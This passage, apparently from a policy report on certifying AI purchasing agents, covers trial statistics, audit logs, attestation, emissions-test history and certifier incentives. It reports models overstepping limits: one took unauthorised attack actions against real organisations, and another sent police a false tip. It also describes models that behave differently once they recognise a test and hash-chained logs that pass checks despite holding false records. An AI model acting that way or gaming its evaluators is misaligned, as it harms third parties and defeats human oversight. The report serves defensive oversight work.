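A certifier is more likely to write 100 situations and run each 300 times. These trials are not independent, because if one run of a situation is clean, the other 299 probably will be too. A standard correction estimates how many independent trials they are worth:

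n′ = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs for each situation, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of those runs, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 trials provide only as much information as about 970 independent ones. The upper limit rises to roughly 1 in 320, so there could be about 1,850 unpermitted actions a month instead of 60. If ρ is 1, the trials are equivalent to only 100 independent ones, and the limit is 3 per cent.

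The certifier can't estimate ρ from a run with no failures, because all the results are identical. It has to assume a value, perhaps one based on earlier versions that did fail. AISI's 100 tasks raise the same difficulty. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never reached the final stage of an attack in them, but if only the 100 tasks count as independent, the true rate at which it would do so could still be as high as 3 per cent.

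Trials also have to resemble the work customers give the agent, including the rare and dangerous parts. Suppose 12 of each customer's 600 monthly consequential actions are changes to a supplier's bank details. If the trials follow the same proportions, only 600 of the 30,000 trials involve such changes, and the limit for them is 1 in 200. All 60 unpermitted actions that the overall limit allows could then be changes to bank details. A standard should set a separate limit for each of the most damaging kinds of action and require enough trials of each.

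A sample of ordinary work can't represent a fraudster's attacks, because a fraudster doesn't choose emails at random. If one wording in a million gets the agent to pay without approval, random trials will almost certainly miss it, but a fraudster who finds it can send it to all 1,000 customers. Skilled testers should therefore attack the system. The certifier should report how long the testers tried, what access they had and what they found, because a failure rate from random trials is a poor guide to the risk from someone searching for failures.

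Research on software reliability, including the NASA study of aircraft software described earlier, reached pessimistic conclusions about testing long before AI agents existed. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if an observer starts with no particular view of a program's failure rate and sees it run for some period without failing, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is only about even. The purchasing agent's 1,000 customers generate nearly 30,000 consequential actions each working day. On this reasoning, 30,000 trials without an unpermitted action would still leave about a one-in-two chance of one on the first day.

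The model and the gate, like the two approvers described earlier, can miss the same cases. If each fails once in 1,000 times, both will fail together once in a million times only if their failures are independent. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had independently written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. An invoice in an unfamiliar currency might lead the model to skip the request for permission and the gate to misread the amount.

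### When a model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that the system behaves the same way in a test as it does in real use. A language model may not, because it responds to everything in the text it receives, including signs that the situation is artificial. In a purchasing test, these might be invoices for round sums, suppliers with invented-sounding names, or a bank that replies instantly. A model can learn to react to such signs without being programmed to, because its training may include both artificial tasks and writing about AI tests.

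A model's reasoning about whether it is in a test can bias the result in either direction. If its reasoning treats the bank as fake, the model may pay without approval because no real money is involved, and the test will overstate the failure rate. The test will understate the rate if the reasoning identifies the exercise as a check on rule-following and the model requests approval more carefully than usual, as it may.

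Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both effects in the text models produced while working. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a claim that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 per cent for the other models. The researchers therefore left Astra out of their replays.

Written reasoning is an incomplete guide, however. In 2 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it acts as intended. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it gave that answer 45 per cent of the time. The question may have prompted some of these answers, but a certifier still can't assume a model has failed to recognise a test just because its reasoning doesn't mention one.

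### The October 2026 disagreement

On 23 October 2026 AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of an incident from AISI's cybersecurity testing in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside its task that affected real people and organisations. Both organisations then examined whether other models would behave similarly. They found that newer Anthropic models did so much less often, but they disagree about how reassuring this is.

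Anthropic restarted the task from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of these replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Anthropic doubts that awareness of being tested explains the difference, according to Brinsa's essay on AI certification, *Safe, as They See It* (2026).

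AISI found the same pattern in its 100 simulated tasks.

| Anthropic model | Runs that reached the final stage of an unauthorised attack |
|---|---:|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% |

But the models released after Mythos 5 were also much more likely to identify the exercise as an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues do not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. They had a similar worry about their own replays, where the transcripts suggested that Opus 5.5 might have behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

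AISI says its evidence can't rule out that test recognition caused the fall, but it doesn't claim that it did. Anthropic has information about how it trained the models that AISI lacks, and this could justify greater confidence. But Anthropic also sells the models, and it had already had to correct itself once that autumn. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic first treated its own summer incidents as mostly operational failures, then concluded in September that it had relied too heavily on what Claude claimed to believe. In that assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

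AISI's caution is the better starting point for a certifier, because the applicant should have to show that a good result will carry over to ordinary use. The certifier can look only at runs in which the model's reasoning doesn't mention a test. If a model has 3,000 clean runs and 70 per cent of them mention a test, 900 are left, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 300. In some of those 900, the model may still have recognised the test without saying so. The certifier can also build tasks from records of real purchasing work, or add and remove signs of a test to see if the failure rate changes.

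Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning treats the situation as simulated, and a certifier should do so. If the purchasing agent pays without approval in a trial, the agent has failed the trial, even if its reasoning treated the bank as fake. The same model might treat a real bank as fake, as Mythos 5 did with real people in July.

A permission standard depends less on settling this disagreement, because the certifier can assume the model will attempt an unapproved payment at every opportunity and test whether any such payment gets past the gate. The model's restraint then matters mainly for routes around the gate that the certifier failed to find.

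### How much access the certifier needs

Some of these checks require only the ability to send the system tasks, while others require access to source code, internal records or the model itself. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe what an auditor gets to examine and how much confidence the result deserves. They designed the levels for audits of whole AI companies, but they are also useful for a single product.

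| Level | Time | Access | Confidence it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through its normal interface, its written reasoning, the ability to switch safety filters on and off, and a limited amount of internal information | Limited, mostly about one system and partly reliant on the company's own statements |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | Partial access to the inside of key systems, samples of training and testing logs, safety documents, records of past incidents, and staff from several departments | Moderate, covering company practices as well as systems |
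| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models, more extensive continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any area of concern | High |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, computing hardware and governance | Very high, enough to detect active deception |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-year if companies invested in protecting confidential information and auditors standardised their methods. The two highest levels still needed technical research.

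The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is especially relevant when a model may recognise that it is being tested. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's evaluations to check that it ran them as described. They also examine the model's internals for signs of behaviour that could distort results, such as deliberate underperformance. A certifier who sees only the model's output has no comparable way to check whether the model behaves well only because it recognises the test.

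The first two levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. In the years before 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution only until the test was over. A dishonest developer could similarly write a gate that works properly only when it detects the certifier's simulated bank. The best protection is for the certifier to read the gate's code, compile the program itself and confirm that customers run the same version.

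For a purchasing agent, the certifier should therefore have complete access to the gate and at least AAL-1 access to the model. Complete access to the gate is realistic because the gate is small and belongs to the applicant. Access to the model is harder to arrange if the software firm licenses the model from another company, which may have no interest in the certificate. The firm would have to negotiate the certifier's access as part of the licence.

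Evaluators have often had to depend on the developer's goodwill. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers restricting what evaluators could see and imposing very short deadlines. AISI and Anthropic cooperated closely on the July incident. A few researchers at each organisation could analyse the full transcripts, and a larger group could read versions with sensitive details removed. The two organisations also arranged for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to review the transcripts. But Brinsa cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September without first giving AISI access. Anthropic hasn't explained why.

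A safe harbour gives the certifier more leverage, because it can withhold the certificate from a developer that refuses access. The standard should list the minimum access and forbid certifiers from accepting less, or developers will choose whichever certifier asks for the least.

### Writing the safety case

By now the certifier has design documents, test results, perhaps a proof, and notes from interviews. The safety case explains how this evidence supports the claim. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why its installation is safe enough, and the regulator can challenge each step of the explanation.

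For the purchasing agent, the main claim depends on several smaller ones.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment and change of bank details passes through the gate | List of credentials, network tests | A banking session saved in the agent's browser |
| The gate classifies actions correctly | Code review, tests with unusual calls | A tool that changes more than its description admits |
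| The gate blocks anything without a valid approval | Formal proof, direct tests | A fault in software that the proof doesn't cover |
| Approvals come from people with authority | Signing records, interviews | A security key that the whole office shares |
| Customers run the version that the certifier tested | Comparison of hashes and settings | A routing rule that sends some work to another model |

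The third column is there because people writing a safety case tend to collect evidence in its favour. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Those involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", and preparing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. One remedy is to have somebody outside the test team try to disprove each supporting claim before the certifier decides.

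Setting out the claims also shows how doubts add up. If the certifier is 95 per cent confident in each of the five claims and the doubts are unrelated, its confidence that all five are true is about 77 per cent. That figure could be anywhere from 75 to 95 per cent, depending on how the doubts overlap. The 95 per cent in the rule of three covers only the uncertainty from running a limited number of trials, so a certificate that applies it to the whole system overstates the certifier's confidence.

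Aguirre, who would require safety and controllability guarantees before anyone builds the most dangerous systems, wants each guarantee to include a probability and a reason to believe it. The assurance levels help with the reason, because they indicate how thoroughly an auditor looked, but a buyer can't tell from "moderate assurance" whether to expect one unpermitted payment a year or 60 a month. A probability alone is no better, since a developer could get an impressive one by running the same easy task 30,000 times.

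Aguirre's demand is reasonable for the gate, where a certifier can combine a proof, a code review and direct tests. It is much harder to meet for a language model, because nobody yet has a sound way to calculate how often a model will do something it has never done in testing. Because a certifier who needs a number may invent one, the certificate should give the measured limit, the number of independent situations it is based on and the level of access, and describe any remaining judgement in words.

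### Recording what nobody tested

Kalkar and colleagues want every verification record to list what the evaluator excluded and explain how each exclusion limits the conclusion. For the purchasing agent, the list might include invoices in languages other than English, tasks that run for several weeks, and cases where two agents work on the same order. It should also include anything the certifier asked to see but the developer withheld.

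Developers will want this list to be short, and certifiers may be tempted to hide gaps behind a general phrase such as "other uses". The safe harbour can discourage this if the developer's legal protection covers only what the certifier tested. If the certificate lists Japanese invoices as untested and the agent pays a forged one without permission, the developer should have to defend the claim under ordinary negligence law. A developer with Japanese customers would then have a reason to pay for those tests.

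## Checking systems after they are deployed

An accurate certificate can become wrong when the system or its use changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. A new model or tool takes the purchasing agent described earlier outside its certified configuration. So does giving it a login to a second bank account or deciding to use it to negotiate contracts, even if nobody changes the software. Kalkar and colleagues also argue that a finding should not automatically carry over to a new workflow, customer base or jurisdiction, because a system's risks depend on how an organisation uses it.

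### Which changes need a new test

Requiring a full examination after every change would make the certificate nearly useless. Suppose an examination takes eight weeks, and the firm adopts a new model every two months on the day it comes out. The certificate would cover the version in use for about five days in every 61. If the certifier could retest only what the new model might affect, and this took a week, the certificate would cover the version in use for about 54 days.

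Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate list the conditions it depends on and the changes that require a new review, and that it be downgraded automatically when such a change occurs. They add that there is no agreement yet on what those changes are. For a permission standard, the safety case can be used to decide what each change requires, because it already lists the claims that support the certificate. A change that can't make any of those claims false requires only notice. If a change could affect some of the claims, those claims need to be retested. A change that replaces the gate or extends what the main claim covers requires full recertification.

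| Change | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A lower payment limit, a new approver appointed in the usual way, a new screen layout for suppliers' messages | Notice within a month |
| A new model version | Targeted retest: whole-system trials and a search for routes around the gate |
| A new tool, or new functions in an old one | Targeted retest: classification of everything the tool can do |
| A new login or data source | Targeted retest: credentials and network |
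| A repair to the gate's code | Targeted retest: the proof and the direct tests |
| A new gate or approval system | Full recertification |
| A new kind of consequential action, or a payment limit above the certified maximum | Full recertification |
| Anything else | Full recertification, unless the certifier agrees to less |

The gate doesn't rely on the model behaving well, so the proof and the direct tests of the gate are still valid for a new model. Only the whole-system trials have to be repeated, and they need less than a day of computing. The certifier should write some new tasks each time, in case the developer has tuned the agent to the old ones.

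Urgent security repairs need an exception. If a repair suspended the certificate, a developer might leave a known vulnerability unfixed to keep its legal protection. The standard could let the developer install the repair immediately, notify the certifier the same day and complete the retest within two weeks. Small changes can also add up to a large one, so the certifier should repeat the full examination when the certificate expires, even if no single change required it.

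These rules depend on the developer knowing about changes to its system and reporting them. A company that supplies the model over the internet could alter it without telling the developer. The certifier therefore needs evidence from the running system.

### What a tamper-evident log can prove

The gate's log is a good place to start. If the log is a hash chain, each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a chain that also used a secret key. The researchers changed, deleted, reordered and forged entries in 500 trials, and the software detected the tampering every time.

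Somebody who holds the key can still rewrite the whole chain. To guard against this, the gate can send its latest hash to the certifier every day, so that a rewritten log will no longer match the hashes already sent. But a hash chain shows only that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them, and they may have been false from the start.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hearsay* that a hash chain can pass its check even when the records in it are false. They added a hash chain to a program that runs an agent and records what it does, then made the program write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

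Records can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, the program rejected the whole reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Faults of this kind affected 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with one company's model. If a purchasing agent's software did the same, the records would not show an auditor that the agent had tried to make three payments together.

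People often miss alterations to an agent's record, even when they read it carefully. When Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records, panels of three people spotted 37 per cent of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10 per cent of the untouched ones. The researchers then kept a second record outside the agent's software and compared the two. In one set of runs, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. These were coding tasks with alterations the researchers had made themselves, so the exact rates may not apply to payments, but comparing against a second record should still work better than reading alone.

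Developers will mostly have to build verifiable logging themselves, because none of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. *Right to History* (2026) makes a similar criticism of LangGraph, a popular toolkit whose pause function can hold an action for human approval but leaves no verifiable history. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers build the logging and deployers protect it from tampering. That division is sensible, but a deployer whose approver has just let through a bad payment may want to alter the log.

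### Proving which software is running

The certifier can't rely on a gate's log if the customer is running a different version from the one it certified. Hardware attestation can help detect this. When a server starts, a security chip computes a hash of the software it loads and signs the result with a key that stays inside the chip. The certifier then compares this hash with the hash of the gate it tested. The hash should also cover the settings, because otherwise a customer could run the certified program but raise its payment limit to $5 million.

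*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers similar features for the much harder task of checking what states do with thousands of AI chips. It concludes that security features inside the chips could give the most detailed view of their use, but that unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges remain, including suppliers that the parties can't trust. A small gate on an ordinary server is easier to check. The model is harder to attest than the gate, especially when another company runs it.

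Baker and colleagues also distinguish checking the computing that somebody declares from checking that there is no undeclared computing. Attestation can establish that the declared server runs the certified gate, but it can't rule out that another server also has the bank login. To check that, the auditor needs to look at where the money went.

### Auditing a year of payments

Suppose an auditor returns after a year and the gate's log lists 7,200 consequential actions. Within minutes, a program can check the signature and expiry time on every approval. Other checks need a person, such as finding out whether the approver had authority that day or whether somebody else was using her security key. Since doing this for all 7,200 actions is impractical, the auditor draws a random sample of 600.

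If 0.5 per cent of the actions lacked valid permission, the probability that the sample contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

An audit of sampled approvals works only if the auditor can recognise a bad one. The auditor must also choose the sample after the year has ended, and already hold the daily hashes of the log, so that nobody can alter the selected entries undetected.

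If the auditor finds no unpermitted actions in the sample, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.5 per cent, or at most 36 a year. If they find one, the best estimate is 12 a year, and the upper limit rises to about 57. A sample of this size can expose a badly run system, but it can't confirm a claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 actions are unpermitted. That would take about 30,000 actions with no violations, or four years of this customer's records.

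The auditor should check rare actions separately. A random sample of 600 actions would contain only about 12 of the year's 144 changes to suppliers' bank details. The auditor should review all 144 because these changes can do so much damage.

The calculation also depends on the log being complete. If the agent made a payment through a banking session saved in its browser, the payment would bypass the gate, and checking every log entry would not reveal it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a company's mail gateway shows four outgoing emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log shows only three, all with valid signatures. Zhao also proves that signatures cannot establish that every action had permission if the only records come from the audited party and that party could have omitted an action.

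The auditor therefore has to reconcile the log with records that somebody else writes. Suppose the gate's log for March lists 1,500 payments and the bank statement shows 1,507. Employees made five of the extra seven through the bank's website, with their own logins. The other two, including one for $40,000, came from the agent's browser. The auditor should also look for payments that are in the log but not on the statement, because these could be rejected transfers or entries that somebody invented.

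This works only if the statement shows who sent each payment. In Zhao's example, people shared the agent's email account, so nobody could tell whether the agent had sent the fourth message. The gate should have its own bank login, which no employee can use.

Actions other than payments leave different traces.

| Action | Outside record | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Bank statement | A shared login hides who paid |
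| Change to a supplier's record | The database's own change history | Database administrators may be able to edit it |
| Email | Mail server's log | It misses messages sent through websites |
| Web form | Network log | Encryption may hide what the agent submitted |
| Contract | Written confirmation from the supplier | The supplier may not reply |

Zhao recommends setting the rule for the verdict before anyone opens the records. One clear violation contradicts the claim that a person approved everything. To support the claim, evidence must show that the records cover every action and that each action complied. If the evidence does neither, the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

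Zhao argues that an auditor shouldn't report a violation merely because the approval records are missing, since someone may have approved the action. That is fair for an audit report, but the developer should still lose its legal protection for that action, as proposed earlier. Otherwise, it would be better off losing records than keeping unfavourable ones.

### Visits, surprise tests and complaints

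A scheduled surveillance audit is the best time to reconcile records, interview staff and find out which changes the developer failed to report. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year and monitoring fast-changing ones continuously. However, people prepare for announced visits. For example, an office where staff share a security key can stop the practice the week before.

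For an unannounced test, the certifier might pick a customer and a day at random and submit an unapproved payment of one cent to its own account. The customer and the bank would have to agree to such tests in advance, without knowing the date. The gate has failed if the payment goes through, but a blocked payment shows only that the gate worked for that call on that day.

These tests are more useful when repeated. Suppose a customer switches off the gate on a tenth of working days, when invoices pile up. One test on a random day has a 10 per cent chance of catching this, and twelve have a 72 per cent chance. The certifier should vary the accounts and amounts so that the system can't recognise the test. It can also send approvers the planted requests under the same agreement.

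Incident reports and complaints can reveal failures that testers didn't imagine, but they can't establish a failure rate because unnoticed failures go unreported. Anthropic, for example, took 72 days to discover that its model had sent police a false murder tip. Complaints also tend to leave out errors that benefit the people who notice them. A supplier who isn't paid will call within weeks, but a fraudster who is paid by mistake won't report it.

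A fall in reported incidents may therefore mean that the system has improved or that people have stopped reporting. The auditor can use the bank reconciliation to find out which. If it turns up eight unapproved payments in a year and the developer reported only two of them, the reports are missing most failures. Relief from liability may make a developer more willing to report failures, but it doesn't help the developer notice them.

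The certifier should also accept complaints directly from suppliers, approvers and the developer's staff. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the few checks ready to use now, though how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

### The cars that passed in the laboratory

The diesel emissions scandal shows what can happen when regulators rely on tests before sale. Carmakers in Europe had to put a prototype of each new model through a fixed laboratory test. The car ran on rollers for 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). The test measured nitrogen oxides, which include nitrogen dioxide, a gas that harms people's health. The limit for diesel cars was 180 milligrams per kilometre under the Euro 5 standard and 80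 under Euro 6, but on the road those cars emitted on average about 800 and 450.

The European Commission's scientists had reported by 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in laboratory tests, but an outside study of cars sold in the United States exposed the worst cases. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars around California with emissions-measuring equipment on board. The award was about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

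For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) measured the NOx emissions of three diesel cars on the road. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both were well below it in the official laboratory test. The third met the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit in the hills.

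This was strong evidence that something was wrong, but not proof of cheating. The team had tested only three cars and warned against generalising. There was also no American road limit for such cars. According to WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017), Daniel Carder said he wouldn't have been surprised by road results three or four times the laboratory ones. A gap of 15 to 35 times was much harder to explain.

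In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of breaking the emissions rules. The company admitted that 11 million cars worldwide contained a "defeat device", the software described earlier that recognised the laboratory test. Neither the carmakers' own checks of cars in use nor the agency's surveillance tests had revealed the problem. Several European governments then retested diesel cars and found that almost all recent models exceeded the limits on the road, some by more than ten times. Defeat devices explained part of the gap, but a car that polluted heavily in normal driving could also pass the old test easily.

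### How Europe added road tests

Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass a test on public roads as well as an improved laboratory test. On the road, the car carries portable instruments that measure its emissions in town, country and motorway traffic. Its average NOx emissions must stay within the laboratory limit multiplied by a "conformity factor", which regulators have tightened in stages.

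| Test for Euro 6 diesel cars | Factor | NOx limit, mg/km |
|---|---:|---:|
| Laboratory | 1 | 80 |
| Road, first stage | 2.1 | 168 |
| Road, new models from January 2020 | 1.43 | 114.4 |
| Road, from September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

The Commission first proposed an initial road limit of 128 milligrams, but the final rule allowed 168. The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), a briefing from the Commission's scientific service, attributes the allowance to measurement uncertainty. However, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) gives a different reason for phasing in the limit, to let manufacturers adapt gradually. A drafter who grants a similar allowance for AI agents should keep the two reasons separate, because the allowance for adapting should have an end date.

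Europe also began checking cars after sale. *Real Driving Emissions*, a history of the rules by the industry association AECC, dates the rules on road-testing cars in use to May 2018. Authorities that approve a model must now test some cars already in use, normally three to ten of each model they select. Separate market surveillance authorities must test one vehicle for every 40,000 registered, with a minimum of five a year, and check the exhaust emissions of at least a fifth of the vehicles they test. The Court of Auditors calculated that the Netherlands must test at least 11 vehicles, three of them for emissions.

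Independent groups can run tests too, although the portable equipment costs about €80,000. Manufacturers must declare any mode that changes how the emissions controls behave, and a later European Union regulation calls for new cars to have an indicator that shows when such a mode is active. A permission gate should similarly record every period when somebody has switched it off.

The road tests seem to have worked. The Joint Research Centre has tested 117 cars on the road since 2015, and all of the roughly 90 approved under the new rules met the limits. But it tested them only under the conditions that the rules define, which exclude aggressive driving and temperatures below −7°C. A carmaker could still design a car that is clean only under those conditions. The Court of Auditors noted that testing cars in use outside those conditions may address this risk.

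Fixing the old cars was less successful. Volkswagen recalled more than 8 million of them in the EU, mostly to install new software. When automobile clubs tested nine recalled vehicles on a motorway cycle, NOx emissions had fallen by only 25 per cent on average, to 590 milligrams per kilometre.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Certifiers of AI agents face the same basic problem as the laboratories that tested vehicle emissions, because a system may recognise the test and behave differently elsewhere. In both cases, the right response is to measure real use with instruments that the manufacturer doesn't control. Bank statements can be used to check an agent's payments, roughly as portable instruments were used to check exhaust. The emissions case also suggests that outsiders should be allowed to test, because a small university project found what official checks had missed.

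Measurement is harder for agents than for cars, though. A car's exhaust comes out of a pipe and can be measured over every kilometre driven, whereas an agent can act through email, websites and databases, and may go months between unpermitted actions. Testing three cars was enough to reveal emissions 15 times the limit, but if a permission gate fails once in 200 payments, a test of three payments will almost always miss the fault.

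Cars of the same model are nearly identical, so finding a defeat device in one is good evidence about the others, but customers set up their AI agents differently, so one careful installation is little evidence about the next. Investigators could also look for the instructions in Volkswagen's software that responded to a test. A language model may respond to signs of a test without any such instructions, so requiring developers to declare special modes won't catch this behaviour.

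In some ways, faults are easier to deal with in AI agents than in cars. A developer that runs its agents centrally can repair them all in a day, and a company that loses $40,000 has a better reason to complain than a driver who can't see the NOx leaving her car.

### Private records and customers' own machines

The West Virginia researchers needed only a car and a public road, but testing a manufacturer's purchasing agent requires access to the company's suppliers, prices and bank account. The standard therefore has to give testers a right of access and set limits on it.

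Zhao recommends that the outside record contain only the fields needed for the verdict. For payments, these are the amount, the account, the invoice number, the approver and the times. The auditor doesn't need the supplier's emails unless a payment fails to match. The matching program can run on the manufacturer's own computers and send the auditor only the mismatches, as long as the auditor has checked the program. For documents that reveal trade secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a small part of the audit team read them on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

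Approval times are also data about employees. A company could use them to punish slow approvers, which would defeat the purpose of recording them, so the standard should allow their use only for checking approvals. Deleting records early protects privacy but may destroy evidence that an injured supplier needs. The gate should therefore keep approval records at least until the deadline for bringing a claim, but it can delete less useful material sooner.

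Some customers will run the whole system on their own machines, where the software firm can't see what happens. The firm's contract would have to require them to admit the certifier, report changes and send attestations. If a customer refuses, its installation should fall outside the certificate, and the firm should tell the customer. The certifier can then visit a random sample of the installations that are still covered. If 5 per cent of those bypass the gate, 59 visits give the certifier a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that does.

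A permission standard can still work for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter. The certifier can hash the model file directly, so it can identify an open model more easily than one that another company runs. If a customer retrains the model, the hash changes and the system needs the same targeted retest as any new version. But whoever released the model can't track or recall its copies, which is another reason to certify the deployed system rather than the model.

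A customer with full control of its machines can remove the permission gate, whether or not the model is open. Logs and attestation may help detect this later, but they can't stop the next payment. The customer's bank can stop it by refusing any transfer from the agent's account that lacks the approver's own authorisation. Many banks already let business customers require a second person to release a transfer, and a customer that runs its own agent should have to switch this on.

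## Choosing, paying and supervising the certifier

Most certifiers are chosen and paid by the companies they examine, and a company that is refused a certificate can hire another certifier. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. If one agency wouldn't give a bank the top rating for a bundle of risky mortgages, the bank could go to another. Investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

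A safe harbour makes a lenient certifier more valuable to a developer. Take the earlier example of a firm whose agents cause $20 million of harm a year. If a certificate halves its liability, the firm ends up $2 million a year better off by meeting the standard properly, but $4 million better off by buying a worthless certificate for $1 million. Without the legal protection, either choice would lose the firm $1 million a year, unless the certificate brought in customers.

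The certifier has its own reasons to be lenient. Suppose it makes a profit of $400,000 a year from the firm and expects to keep the contract for five years. Refusing to certify the firm's system would then cost it $2 million. If the chance of being caught passing a bad system is one in ten, the penalty has to exceed $20 million to make refusing more profitable. A certifier also has a reputation to protect, but partly among the developers that hire it, some of which want an easy examination.

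### A privacy seal and a breast implant

TRUSTe, an American company, sold websites a seal for good privacy practices and told the public that it rechecked every holder each year. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), it failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled the case in November 2014 for $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review. The company said it had missed fewer than a tenth of the reviews due in that period. That is a fair point about scale, but anyone looking at a seal could not tell whether TRUSTe had skipped a review of that website.

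The economist Benjamin Edelman had already found a worse problem in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*. About 5.4 per cent of the sites TRUSTe certified were untrustworthy by a security company's tests for such things as spyware and junk email, compared with 2.5 per cent of other sites. A visitor who took TRUSTe's seal as a good sign would have been misled. Edelman argued that this was because dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal and TRUSTe's rules were easy to meet. Sites certified by BBBOnLine, a stricter programme, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

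TRUSTe also ran a safe harbour under American law on children's privacy, which lets a website comply by following the rules of a private programme that the FTC has approved. In 2017 TRUSTe paid $100,000 to settle claims by New York's attorney general that it hadn't properly checked children's websites for prohibited tracking.

The consequences were much more serious at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. European law required a private certifier to audit PIP's quality system, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV visited eight times between November 1998 and November 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world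 had the implants. Because PIP collapsed, many of the women sued TÜV.

One was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sought €40,000 in compensation. She argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. It left liability to national law. The German courts rejected Schmitt's claim. French courts contradicted one another for years, until an appeal court in Paris found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

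TÜV argued that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job was to audit a quality system. Both claims are true, and both are reasons to write the certifier's duties into the standard. For the purchasing agent, these duties should include the surprise tests and the comparison with bank statements described earlier. The EU now requires an unannounced audit of manufacturers like PIP at least once every five years, which is still infrequent.

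A certifier that skips a required check should be liable to the people harmed as a result. The draft Great American AI Act, one of the two federal proposals, would instead give verifiers immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, according to Kalkar and colleagues. If the developer also had a safe harbour, an injured person might have nobody left to sue. The argument for some protection is that a small non-profit could not survive one large claim, so few would take on the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest a reasonable compromise, protecting auditors only if they have followed established best practices and avoiding a gap in liability. But several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would benefit from such protection.

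### What accreditors and states demand

Accreditation is the usual way to keep certifiers honest. Under ISO/IEC 17065, a product certifier can't design or sell the products it certifies, or advise its clients on them. Whoever evaluates a product can't also decide whether to certify it. The certifier can still take its fee from the applicant, and it must have insurance or reserves to cover its liabilities.

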